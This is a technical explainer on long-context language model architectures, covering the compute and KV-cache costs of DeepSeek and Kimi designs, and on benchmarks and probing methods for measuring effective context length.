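*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOPs per token and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 needs. V4-Flash needs 10% of the FLOPs and 7% of the KV cache. The FLOP figures are estimates, measured in what DeepSeek calls "equivalent FP8 FLOPs".

The next table provides a check based on the published dimensions. It counts every operation once, regardless of precision, and again assumes that V3.2's selector has 64 heads of 128 numbers each.

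| Billion FLOPs for one token at position one million | V3.2 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 74 | 98 |
| Main attention | 33 | 74 |
| Selector | 999 | 123 |
| Total | 1,106 | 295 |

The ratio is 27%, as published. V4-Pro uses more compute than V3.2 for both the weights and the main attention. The entire saving comes from the selector, which accounts for 90% of V3.2's arithmetic at this position. V4-Pro has a selector in only half of its layers, and each selector scores a quarter as many entries.

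"FP8" refers to numbers stored in 8 bits. Chips can generally perform about twice as many operations per second when the numbers have half as many bits, so a count in equivalent FP8 FLOPs treats a 16-bit operation as two operations and a 4-bit operation as half of one. DeepSeek states these proportions in its paper on the next model. V4's selector works in 4 bits, so its operations count as half. The weights of V4's experts also have 4 bits, but current chips multiply them by 8-bit inputs no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so here those operations count in full.

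Applying these proportions, with 16 bits for the main attention and 8 bits for V3.2's selector, gives 1,139 billion for V3.2 and 307 billion for V4-Pro. The ratio is again 27%, because the doubled main attention happens to cancel out the halved selector. But for V4-Flash, a plain count gives 12% of V3.2's FLOPs, while the weighted count gives the published 10%.

The baseline affects the result far more than the precision does. V3.2 is already a sparse model, and DeepSeek trained it on texts of at most 128K tokens, so a V3.2 that reads a million tokens is hypothetical. V4-Pro's advantage is smaller within the range V3.2 was built for. By the same weighted count, V4-Pro needs about 80% of V3.2's compute at position 10,000 and 53% at position 131,072. At position 1,000 the two are about equal, since V4-Pro has more active parameters. Compared with a dense model of the same shape as DeepSeek-V3,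 V4-Pro would need only about 2% of the FLOPs at one million tokens. A figure like "27% of the compute" is therefore incomplete without the baseline model and the position.

The cache figure is also easy to reproduce. V4 stores 448 of an entry's 512 numbers in 8 bits and the 64 that encode position in 16 bits, which makes 576 bytes, and a selector key adds 64 bytes. A compressed sparse layer uses 160 bytes per token and a heavily compressed one uses 4.5. All the layers together add about 4.9 KB per token, or 4.9 GB for a million tokens. V3.2 would need about 47 KB per token in a similar format. DeepSeek also mentions a reduction to 2% relative to a model with grouped-query attention, eight key-value heads and 16-bit storage, but part of that reduction comes from using fewer bits.

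### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: sharing between layers

DeepSeek replaced this design within five months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a model with 40 layers and no heavily compressed attention. The model has 552 billion parameters, plus 196 billion in lookup tables of vectors for short token sequences. Its first two layers use only a sliding window of 128 tokens. Each of the other 38 attends to 512 selected entries and the 128 most recent tokens, so no layer has a span of more than 640.

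The layers share more than in earlier designs. Only four of them produce entries for the long-range cache, and the others read what an earlier layer has stored. Three of the four are in the lower half of the stack and store one entry for every two tokens. The fourth, in the upper half, stores one for every token, which brings the total to 2.5 entries per token. With 4-bit numbers, each entry takes 356 bytes including its selector key and scaling factors, which gives the published 890 bytes per token. A million tokens of context therefore fit into 0.9 GB, plus a few megabytes for the recent tokens in the sliding windows. V4-Flash needs about four times as much per token.

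The layers also share selections, with 30 of the 38 having no selector and reusing the latest selection from a layer below. Three selectors in the lower half score $t/2$ entries each, and one in the upper half scores all $t$. The other four each score at most 16,384 candidates, which the first selector in the upper half picks in blocks of eight. At position one million, the selectors score about 2.6 million entries for each new token, compared with 7.5 million in V4-Pro and 61 million in V3.2. The selectors also have half as many heads as V4's.

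DeepSeek reports that the compute for generating a token rises by only a quarter between 4K and one million tokens of context. This figure counts a 16-bit operation as 1, an 8-bit operation as 0.5 and a 4-bit operation as 0.25. Calculating from the model's dimensions gives an increase of 28% with this weighting, close to the published value, and about 60% if all operations count equally. The weighting makes the growth look smaller because nearly all the compute that grows with context in this model is 4-bit selector arithmetic.

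The other major change reduces the compute needed to process input tokens. The upper 20 layers derive their long-range cache entries from the output of layer 20 instead of their own inputs, so most input tokens only have to pass through the lower half of the model. The upper half processes just the last 128 input tokens, to fill its sliding windows. DeepSeek says this last step is an approximation with a negligible effect on the answers.

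As a result, 8 billion parameters are active during prefill and 16 billion during decoding. Unlike in the models discussed so far, an input token needs about half as many FLOPs as an output token at the same position. An estimate that uses a single value for $N$ will therefore be wrong for one of the phases.

### Recurrent layers

A recurrent or linear-attention layer doesn't keep separate entries for past tokens. *Speed Always Wins*, a survey of efficient architectures (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), derives linear attention from ordinary attention. With softmax, the layer must compare the query with each key separately. Without softmax, it can compute $q(K^TV)$ instead of $(qK^T)V$. The product $K^TV$ doesn't contain the query, and its size depends only on the lengths of a key and a value.

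The small example from the first section, with the query (2, 0), shows the effect.

| Token | Key | Value | Key × value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 10 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 50 | (0, 50) | (10, 50) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 30 | (30, 30) | (40, 80) |

Multiplying the query by the final total gives 2 × 40 + 0 × 80 = 80. The three keys sum to (2, 2), and multiplying the query by that sum gives 4. The layer divides 80 by 4 and outputs 20. An average of the three values weighted by the unmodified scores of 2, 0 and 2 is also 20, while softmax gave about 23. The machine can now delete the three keys and values, because later queries can be answered from the two totals alone. The totals would still be the same size after a thousand more tokens, although the numbers in them would change.

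The drawback is interference, which occurs when two tokens with similar keys add to the same numbers and the layer cannot separate them afterwards. Sun and colleagues report that plain linear attention performs worse than softmax attention on tasks that require recalling details from a long text.

Kimi Delta Attention, from Moonshot AI, reduces this problem by correcting the state instead of just adding to it. In simplified notation, *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update as

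$$W_i = W_{i-1}D_i + \beta_i\,(v_i - W_{i-1}D_i k_i)\otimes k_i.$$

The matrix $W$ is the state. $D_i$ shrinks its contents slightly, by a separate factor for each dimension of the key, so old information fades at different rates. $W_{i-1}D_i k_i$ is the value that the state returns for the new key. The layer subtracts this value from the new value $v_i$ and writes the difference to the state with strength $\beta_i$.

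*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares Kimi Delta Attention with Gated DeltaNet, an older rule that has a single fading factor per head, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Kimi Delta Attention improved mathematics results by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The AliceAI model still uses full attention in every fourth layer.

Kimi K3 uses nearly the same ratio, with 69 recurrent layers and 24 full-attention layers, which store compressed latents. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, based on the released configuration, that the full-attention layers are every fourth layer plus the last one.

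According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each recurrent layer in Kimi K3 keeps its state as one 128 by 128 matrix per head. With 96 heads per layer and two bytes per number, the 69 layers hold 217 MB of state per request, whether the request contains ten tokens or a million. Fading, correcting and reading the state takes about seven operations per stored number, or 0.8 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 208 billion for the weights.

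An attention span, strictly speaking, doesn't exist in such a layer, because it processes no individual past entries. One can still express its cost in terms of the full-attention layers. In arithmetic, one recurrent layer of K3 is equivalent to attending to about 56 entries, and in memory to storing about 2,700. (This assumes that the full-attention layers work on latents of 512 numbers during decoding, as in DeepSeek-V3. Their cache entries are the same size as DeepSeek's.)

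The 24 full-attention layers account for nearly all the growth in compute. Each past token adds 4.7 million FLOPs, more than in Llama 3.1 70B, and from about position 44,000 attention takes more compute than the 104 billion active parameters. At position one million, generating a token takes 4.9 trillion FLOPs, about 17 times as many as in V4-Pro. The mean attention span is about 258,000 entries, compared with 4,600 in V4-Pro, or about 12,300 if its selector is converted into equivalent entries. Replacing three quarters of the layers with recurrent ones divides the context-dependent compute by almost four, but compute in the remaining quarter still grows with every token.

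Moonshot addressed this in November 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it kept the 69 recurrent layers and converted the other 24 to DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each query attends to up to 2,048 selected positions. The selector has 32 heads of 128 numbers. On the same assumptions as before, the compute for a token at position one million falls by a factor of 12, from 4.9 to 0.42 trillion FLOPs. The cache grows from 27 to 33 KiB per token because it also holds the selector's keys, so comparing the two models by cache size alone would suggest that K3.1 Pro needs more compute.

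### The designs side by side

The table below gives each layer type's span at a position $t$ late enough to be past all window and selection limits. Memory is for one request and assumes 16-bit numbers except in the DeepSeek models. The last column gives the FLOPs that each additional token of context adds to generating one token, with no discount for low precision. ZGCM-1's value is low partly because it is a smaller model, with far fewer and smaller heads than the DeepSeek and Kimi models.

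| Model | Maximum window | Attention span by layer type | Memory retained | FLOPs added per token of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 80 layers: $t$ | 328 KB per token | 2.6 million |
| ZGCM-1 | 256K | 27 layers: 128; 5 layers: $t$ | 20 KB per token + 14 MB | 0.08 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128K | 61 layers: 2,048, after scoring $t$ | 47 KB per token | 1.0 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1M | 30 layers: 1,152, after scoring $t/4$; 31 layers: $t/128$ + 128 | 4.9 KB per token + a few MB | 0.19 million |
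| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1M | 2 layers: 128; 38 layers: 640, with 8 selectors that score about $2.5t$ in total | 0.9 KB per token + a few MB | 0.02 million |
| Kimi K3 | 1M | 69 layers: fixed state; 24 layers: $t$ | 28 KB per token + 217 MB | 4.7 million |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1M | 69 layers: fixed state; 24 layers: 2,048, after scoring $t$ | 34 KB per token + 217 MB | 0.2 million |

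## How is effective context length measured by tests?

Attention spans and cache sizes follow from a model's design, but effective context length does not. Testers have to give the model longer and longer texts and find out where its answers get worse. They choose a task, build versions of it at several lengths (usually doubling from 4K or 8K tokens upwards), score the answers and set a pass mark $m$. If $s(L)$ is the score at length $L$, the effective context length is

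$$L_{\text{eff}} = \max\{L : s(L) \ge m\}.$$

Doubling the context length at each step makes the result coarse. A model that passes at 64K tokens and fails at 128K gets an effective length of 64K, although its score may drop below the passing threshold anywhere in between. If the model passes at the longest length tested, the result is only a lower bound.

Token counts for the same text also vary between models. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) count tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer, and their 512K-token inputs often exceed 600K tokens for commercial models. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) avoids the problem by setting lengths in characters, from 10,000 to one million.

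Long tests are expensive, which limits how many lengths and questions they include. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that one experiment at 220K tokens with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, cost about $800. At 320K tokens, OpenAI's service returned only errors, although the model's stated window is 400K.

### From hidden sentences to whole documents

The simplest task is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model for the information in that sentence. A typical needle is a sentence giving 12345 as the special magic number for some keyword, and the model has to return the number for that keyword. Nearly all long-context models pass this test, so passing it is little evidence that a model can handle harder uses of the context.

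*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended the needle-in-a-haystack test to 13 tasks of four kinds. Some hide several needles and ask for one or all of them. In the hardest version, the haystack consists entirely of needles with other keywords. Others require several steps. For example, one line sets X1 to 12345, another far away sets X2 equal to X1, and the model must list every variable with the value 12345. The model can recognize that the second line is relevant only if it has connected that line with the first. Counting tasks, such as naming the most frequent words, depend on the whole text. The last group puts a paragraph that answers a question among many that do not.

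In most of these tasks the question repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the right place by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this shortcut. In one example, the needle is that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A two-hop version replaces Dresden with Saxony in the question, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in the state of Saxony.

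A needle, the sentence hidden in a long text for a model to find, is artificial even when it shares no words with the question. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that a needle is easier to find when it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and that a single sentence can hold only simple evidence. Its test instead uses pairs of claims about novels, written by people who had read them.

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real documents from fields such as law, medicine and news. Its 1,500 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, cover tasks such as putting events in order, finding contradictions and comparing versions of a program. The documents come in six lengths from 8K to 256K tokens, with 250 questions at each length. Because the time people needed to write a realistic question rose steeply with document length, five leading models drafted the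 questions and experts checked them.

### Where RULER and NoLiMa set the pass mark

RULER has a fixed pass mark of 85.6%. This is the average score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on texts of 4K tokens, the longest it accepts. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models with 500 examples per task at each length up to 128K. All 17 had stated windows of at least 32K, but only about half reached the mark at 32K. Llama 3.1 70B had a window of 128K but an effective length of 64K.

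In NoLiMa, Modarressi and colleagues set each model's passing score at 85% of its base score, which they measure on texts of at most 1,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from a base score of 99.3% to 69.7% at 32K tokens, and most of the other models had lost more than half of their base score by that length. Llama 3.1 70B passed only up to 2K tokens, compared with 64K on RULER.

A fixed mark shows how long a text can be before the answers fall below a certain quality, while a relative mark shows how far length degrades the model's own performance. Hsieh and colleagues noticed that the two conflicted for LWM, a 7-billion-parameter model with a window of one million tokens, whose scores declined slowly but were below the fixed mark from the start.

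### One curve, two effective lengths

The table applies both kinds of mark to three score curves from RULER. The relative mark is 85% of each model's score at 4K, with the 4K score standing in for NoLiMa's base score. The GradientAI model is a version of Llama 3 70B with its window extended to one million tokens.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length, fixed mark (85.6%) | Effective length, relative mark |
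|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64K | 64K |
| GradientAI Llama 3 70B | 95.1 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 16K | 64K |
| LWM 7B | 82.3 | 78.4 | 73.7 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | below 4K | 16K |

The same answers give the GradientAI model an effective length four times as long under the relative mark as under the fixed one. The model misses the fixed mark at 32K by 0.2 points and clears the relative mark at 64K by less than 0.1. With 6,500 answers per length, sampling error alone can shift a score by up to about 0.9 points either way, so another run could produce 32K under both marks.

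The two thresholds agree for Llama 3.1 70B, so the gap between its 64K on RULER and 2K on NoLiMa must come from the tasks. GPT-4.1, which has a window of one million tokens, shows how the choice of threshold affects effective length within NoLiMa. It scores 87.5% at 8K, 84.9% at 16K and 79.8% at 32K. NoLiMa's threshold for this model is 82.5% (85% of its base score of 97.0%), which gives an effective length of 16K. RULER's fixed threshold would give 8K.

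The next table varies the task for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with a 128K window, while keeping the threshold at 85% of the model's score on the shorter texts. The NoLiMa and RULER scores come from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026). The reading test comes from *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, 2026), and its scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

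| Task | Score on shorter texts | Pass mark | Last score that passes | Next score | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa | 36.7 | 31.2 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 8K |
| RULER question answering | 86.4 | 73.4 | 77.0 | 71.4 | 32K |
| Reading test | 56.5 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 30.2 | about 52K |

The 52K figure is the least reliable. Wang and colleagues used each text at its natural length because cutting or padding it could affect the answers. But their short texts come from one set of questions and their long ones from another, so the task changes along with the length. They also use a different criterion, a drop of more than 30%, although it gives the same result here.

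The same model's results on NoLiMa also show a weakness of relative pass marks. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* proposes a change to how a model encodes token positions, which raises Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7 to 56.5 at 4K and from 27.2 to 43.8 at 16K. The modified model scores higher at 16K than the original does at 4K, but its effective length is still 8K because its pass mark has also risen.

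### Results for models from 2025 and 2026

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) has 6,438 test items, most of them at eight lengths from 8K to one million tokens, and covers 26 models. It scores each ability, such as retrieval, reasoning, code or memory of a conversation, without setting a pass mark. It plots the score against length and takes the average height of the curve, once up to 128K and once up to one million. A third component is the score on realistic documents at their original lengths. ATLAS combines the three components with a harmonic mean, which pulls the total towards a model's weakest area.

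| Model | Score up to 128K (rank) | Score up to 1M (rank) | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.8 (1) | 68.5 (2) | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 (2) | 70.5 (1) | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 (3) | 67.8 (3) | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 (4) | 58.2 (8) | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 (8) | 59.1 (7) | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (without reasoning) | 43.5 (23) | 27.6 (24) | 37% |

Twenty of the 26 models change rank between the two columns, seven of them by at least two places. The top two models may have swapped places by chance, because their scores at 128K are 0.7 points apart and each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. GPT-5.2's fall is too large to be chance. Its retrieval average drops from 88 to 47 while its average for learning from examples in the prompt stays at 98, a difference that a single effective length would hide.

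The component for realistic documents is the same in both columns, which makes every decline look smaller. Huang and colleagues also cut out the middle of any text that exceeds a model's window, which can make declines look larger. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a window of 128K, so it never receives a complete text at the three longest lengths. These lengths make up most of the average, with the stretch from 512K to one million tokens alone accounting for half. For such models, the score up to one million tokens therefore partly measures the maximum window.

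In LongBench Pro (January 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 46 models, with an average score of 73.4 out of 100. It scored 74.5 at 8K tokens and 71.8 at 256K. If the threshold is 85% of its 8K score, its effective length is therefore at least 256K, but it would miss RULER's fixed threshold even at 8K.

The same test is often relevant to claims about very large windows because it includes MiniMax-Text-01, which has a stated window of four million tokens and scored 45.0. Only 9 of the 25 models with a 128K window scored higher, although Chen and colleagues write that most did. Some of those nine beat it even though the test cut the longest documents to fit their windows, so accepting more text did not make MiniMax-Text-01 better at using it. The 45.0 is an average over documents of up to 256K tokens, about a sixteenth of the stated window, so it is not an effective length and does not show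 how the model performs at one or four million tokens.

LEAPS, from October 2026, tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not GPT-6 Astra. At 512K tokens, the commercial models get nearly everything right on tasks that require finding a fact in the text, so Yen and colleagues test two other abilities. State tracking means following a series of changes, such as working out which cup a ball is under after many swaps. Pattern learning means predicting something from many past observations, such as a chess player's next move from earlier games.

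On three of the state-tracking tasks, the commercial models often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing. In a selection of models tested from 8K to 128K, scores on the new tasks fell by up to 80%. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a model has an effective length of at least 512K for finding facts, even if the model can't reliably follow a long series of swaps at that length.

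### When a falling score has another cause

In many tests, lengthening the input also makes the problem larger. A longer cup-swapping input contains more swaps, and missing one can make the answer wrong. In ATLAS's reasoning task, the model has to follow links in a network, and longer inputs contain larger networks. A lower score on a longer input may therefore be due to the added steps rather than the added tokens.

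Yen and colleagues reply that a person with enough time could solve every state-tracking task, and that the amount of information to remember stays about the same at any input length. This shows that the tasks are fair, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of steps. Their pattern-learning tasks are better evidence. More observations should make prediction easier in these tasks, yet scores still decline at long lengths, so harder problems can't explain the decline.

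Testers can also keep the problem fixed and add only irrelevant text. Dhara and Sheth (2026) did this in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* with two sets of 200 questions. When they lengthened the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where the answer is in one passage. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, it fell from 57.5% to 30.5%. If effective length is the longest input at which the model keeps 85% of its 256-token accuracy, it would be at least 2,048 tokens for SQuAD and only 256 for HotpotQA. The study is small, and it kept at most 256 tokens around each answer, so some HotpotQA questions may have lacked a necessary fact at every length.

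Context length itself seems to affect performance. According to Dhara and Sheth's summary, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance can decline in longer contexts even when the model retrieves all the relevant evidence.

Test scores also depend on where the evidence is placed, because models often use information at the beginning or end of a text better than information in the middle. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that RULER gives one score per length and doesn't show this effect. Modarressi and colleagues put each needle at 26 evenly spaced positions and average the results. On their two-hop questions, longer texts lowered the scores even for needles near the beginning or end. Dhara and Sheth always put the evidence at the end, after the irrelevant text. In longer tests, that arrangement would favour models with sliding windows,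 because most layers could still attend to the evidence.

Contamination, where a model has seen the test material in training, usually makes the effective length look too long, because the model can answer from memory without using the text. When the question-answering inputs in RULER got long enough, the score of Yi-34B, one of the models tested, fell close to what it achieved with no document. Part of its score at those lengths may therefore have come from memory.

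Test designers limit this in several ways. RULER uses mostly artificial texts, and LEAPS uses chess games from January to May 2026 and can generate new data for later models. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer, and some of its needles contradict common knowledge. LongBench Pro has a related problem because the five models that drafted its questions take five of the top six places. They may have an advantage on their own questions, or they may have been the best models available.

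Limits on output can also look like limits on context. LEAPS gives reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens to think, and Yen and colleagues found that these models often used them up without making much progress. As a result, some did worse than their base models. A larger allowance might raise their effective context length, but it would require more decoding steps.

Hsieh and colleagues recommend RULER as a convenient check on a model's behaviour, and advise against preferring it to realistic tests such as *One Thousand and One Pairs*. They chose tasks that most models can do at 4K, so that a drop at longer lengths would be easy to see. Such tasks become less useful as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that the leading models had nearly perfect scores on RULER's counting tasks, and replaced them with harder ones for ATLAS. They kept artificial tasks alongside realistic ones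 because the answers to artificial tasks depend only on the input, and failures are easier to trace to a particular ability. Across their 26 models, scores on the artificial tasks up to 128K account for only 61% of the variation in scores on the more realistic ones. Kimi K2.6, for instance, ranks 18th on the artificial tasks and 6th on the more realistic ones.

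## How is context use measured from predictions and attention weights?

Benchmark tests need only a model's answers. Researchers who can also see the probability a model assigns to each token, or the numbers inside its layers, can measure more directly which parts of a context matter. They can remove or scramble distant text and record how much worse the predictions get. They can also read the attention weights or, in recurrent layers, estimate how much of the fixed-size state affects later outputs. These methods describe how a model uses the entries it processes, but they don't count those entries.

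### Removing distant text

A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. A truncation test computes the loss once with all earlier text and once with only the last $k$ tokens, then averages the difference over $N$ tokens:

$$\Delta(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log p(x_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens}) - \log p(x_i \mid \text{last } k \text{ tokens})\Big].$$

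If $\Delta(2{,}000)$ is near zero, text more than 2,000 tokens back hardly helped prediction on average. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. Uniform guessing among ten tokens would give a perplexity of 10.

*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) ran this test on the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million parameters that accepts 8,192 tokens. On a collection of old books, the model's perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context. The paper also tested a version in which every layer attends to only the last 256 tokens. Information can travel about 5,000 tokens across this version's 22 layers, but its perplexity stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens of context. How far information can travel through stacked windows is therefore a poor guide to how far back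 a model uses context.

They then left the nearest 2,000 tokens intact and either shuffled the older text or replaced it with text from another book. Neither change notably affected overall perplexity.

A few kinds of token benefited from distant text, mainly rare words and names that the model could copy from it. In one book, the model had to predict the number in "Chapter V", and the previous chapter heading was 2,300 tokens earlier. Changing that heading from IV to V raised the loss on the number by more than 10, which means its probability fell by a factor of over 20,000.

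Such cases barely affect an average. Suppose truncation cuts the probability of one token in a hundred from 0.5 to 0.005 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The average loss rises by only 0.046 and perplexity by about 5%, although the model can now hardly predict that one token.

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measure a minimal context length for each token instead of using an average. This length is the smallest number of preceding tokens with which the model ranks the correct next token first, by a margin of at least 0.2 in probability. For Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, 75 to 80% of the predictions in texts of up to 7,000 tokens needed at most the last 96 tokens.

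Vakilian and colleagues counted only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, which probably favours easy ones, such as the end of a common phrase. They also tried a stricter criterion, which required the whole probability distribution to stay close to the one produced with full context. Short contexts met this criterion less often, and some predictions needed nearly the entire text.

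### Scrambling text, and choosing what to remove

Scrambling distant words shows whether a model uses their order or only their presence. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) found that shuffling the words within each sentence, or deleting everything except nouns, removed less than 15% of the usable information in Wikipedia text.

Scrambled text can also serve as a control. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, found that perplexity falls as the context grows even in random sequences of tokens, which have no long-range meaning. He therefore measured how much each additional token of ordered context lowers perplexity, and subtracted the reduction produced by the same text in scrambled order. In ten collections of text from six language families, the difference was roughly inversely proportional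 to distance.

A token 500 tokens back helps about a tenth as much as one 50 tokens back, but there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 back as between 10 and 100, so the two ranges contribute about equally in total. This is compatible with most single predictions needing fewer than 100 tokens, because small gains from many distant tokens add up. The measurements end at about 1,000 tokens, so they don't show whether the pattern continues to 100,000.

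Low perplexity can also hide failure on the tokens that matter. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) gives an example from arithmetic. It uses Llama 2 7B with its position numbers compressed so that the model can read longer texts. At 16,384 tokens, this change cut perplexity from over 100 to about 15, but perplexity on the digits of the answer was about 16, worse than the 10 that random guessing would give.

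The result of a truncation test also depends on which text the tester deletes. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus answered at least 95% of a set of simple questions correctly when the facts were hidden in 32K tokens of filler. With only a quarter of the text left, its accuracy was 30% when text was deleted without regard to where the facts were, and 95% when only filler was deleted. The drop to 30% is mostly due to missing facts, so it is little evidence of how the model uses a long context.

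Tasks that draw on a whole document can show gains that average loss would miss. As *LooGLE v2* (2025) restored more of the middle of long documents, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 16.0 with 16K tokens to 24.2 with 128K.

Replacing the evidence, instead of deleting it, keeps the length fixed. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?*, swap the sentence that supports the answer for a similar but wrong one, and measure

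$$G = M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{swapped}},$$

where $M$ is the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer. If $M$ falls from 3 to 0.5, the evidence was worth 2.5. If it stays at 3, the model did not need the evidence. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on sequences of 16K tokens, $G$ was small when the evidence was far from the question in a long text. A likely reason is that training sequences usually contain several shorter documents. In the 16K sequences, 73% of the training signal came from tokens with less than 4K tokens of their own document before them.

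### Mean distance and the 75% count

Attention weights are available for any open model with softmax attention. For one new token in one head, let $a_j$ be the weight on past token $j$ and $d_j$ its distance. The mean distance and the 75% count are

$$\bar d = \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad n_{75} = \min\Big\{|S| : \sum_{j\in S} a_j \ge 0.75\Big\},$$

where $S$ is any set of past tokens. To find $n_{75}$, one sorts the weights from largest to smallest and adds them up until they reach 0.75. In the following example, a token attends to the ten tokens before it.

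| Tokens back | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Weight × distance | 4.00 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The bottom row adds up to a mean distance of 6.28. The three largest weights, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.16, add up to 0.76, so the 75% count is 3.

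Some papers use entropy, $H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$, which does not require a cut-off. Here it is 1.74, and $e^{1.74}$ is about 5.7, so the weights are as spread out as equal weights on about 5.7 tokens would be. Entropy and the 75% count ignore distance. Swapping the weights of the first and the latest token (0.40 and 0.20) would change neither, but it would reduce the mean distance from 6.28 to 4.48.

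### The 2025 study of attention sparsity

In *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, Synk, Hoover and colleagues (2025) computed the 75% count for Llama 3 8B on 50 samples of 4,000 tokens, each made of several Wikipedia excerpts. They counted the entries for the last token of each sample, separately for each of a layer's 32 heads. Most heads needed only a small fraction of the 4,000 entries. The first layer spread its attention more widely than layer 16.

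Synk and colleagues tested whether a model could do without the entries that share the remaining 25%, which the count alone doesn't show. They ran the RULER benchmark on a version of Llama 3 8B that GradientAI had trained for contexts of 262K tokens, and let each head use only the $k$ entries with the highest scores.

| Entries used | Score at 8K | Score at 32K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
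| 2 | 70.6 | 68.0 | 64.8 |
| 128 | 87.2 | 85.2 | 73.6 |
| 2,048 | 89.4 | 84.5 | 64.6 |
| 8,192 | not run | 84.9 | 58.5 |
| All | 90.3 | 85.0 | 75.2 |

At 32K tokens, 128 entries (0.4% of the context) were enough to match full attention. The paper concludes that 1% of the entries or fewer can always preserve 95% of the full score. The results at 128K support this less strongly, because the score was lower with 8,192 entries than with two. A larger selection should be closer to full attention, so noise or a technical problem probably affected some of these runs.

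The number of entries needed also varied greatly by task, so a sparsity figure describes a model on a particular task. To reach 95% of the full score, the model needed 0.001% of the entries for finding a single needle but 8.87% for counting words. At 128,000 tokens, those percentages are about one entry and more than 11,000 entries.

In another test, the model found a needle among one million tokens using only ten entries per head. It had first processed the whole input with full attention, so this result applies only to decoding. Using so few entries also requires finding the right ten, which a selector does in sparse attention designs.

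### Tokens that attract attention without content

In the ten-token example, the first token has the largest weight. This is typical of real models, where the first token is often just a marker for the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the start marker received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B. In 80% of that model's heads, the marker's average weight was above 0.3.

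Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head has to assign weight even when no token is relevant. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker's value vector is very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the layer's output when it attends to the marker.

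Sinks distort both attention measures. Excluding the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to one lowers the mean distance in the example from 6.28 to 3.80 and raises the 75% count from 3 to 4. Because the sink stays at the beginning of the text, it distorts the mean distance more as the context grows.

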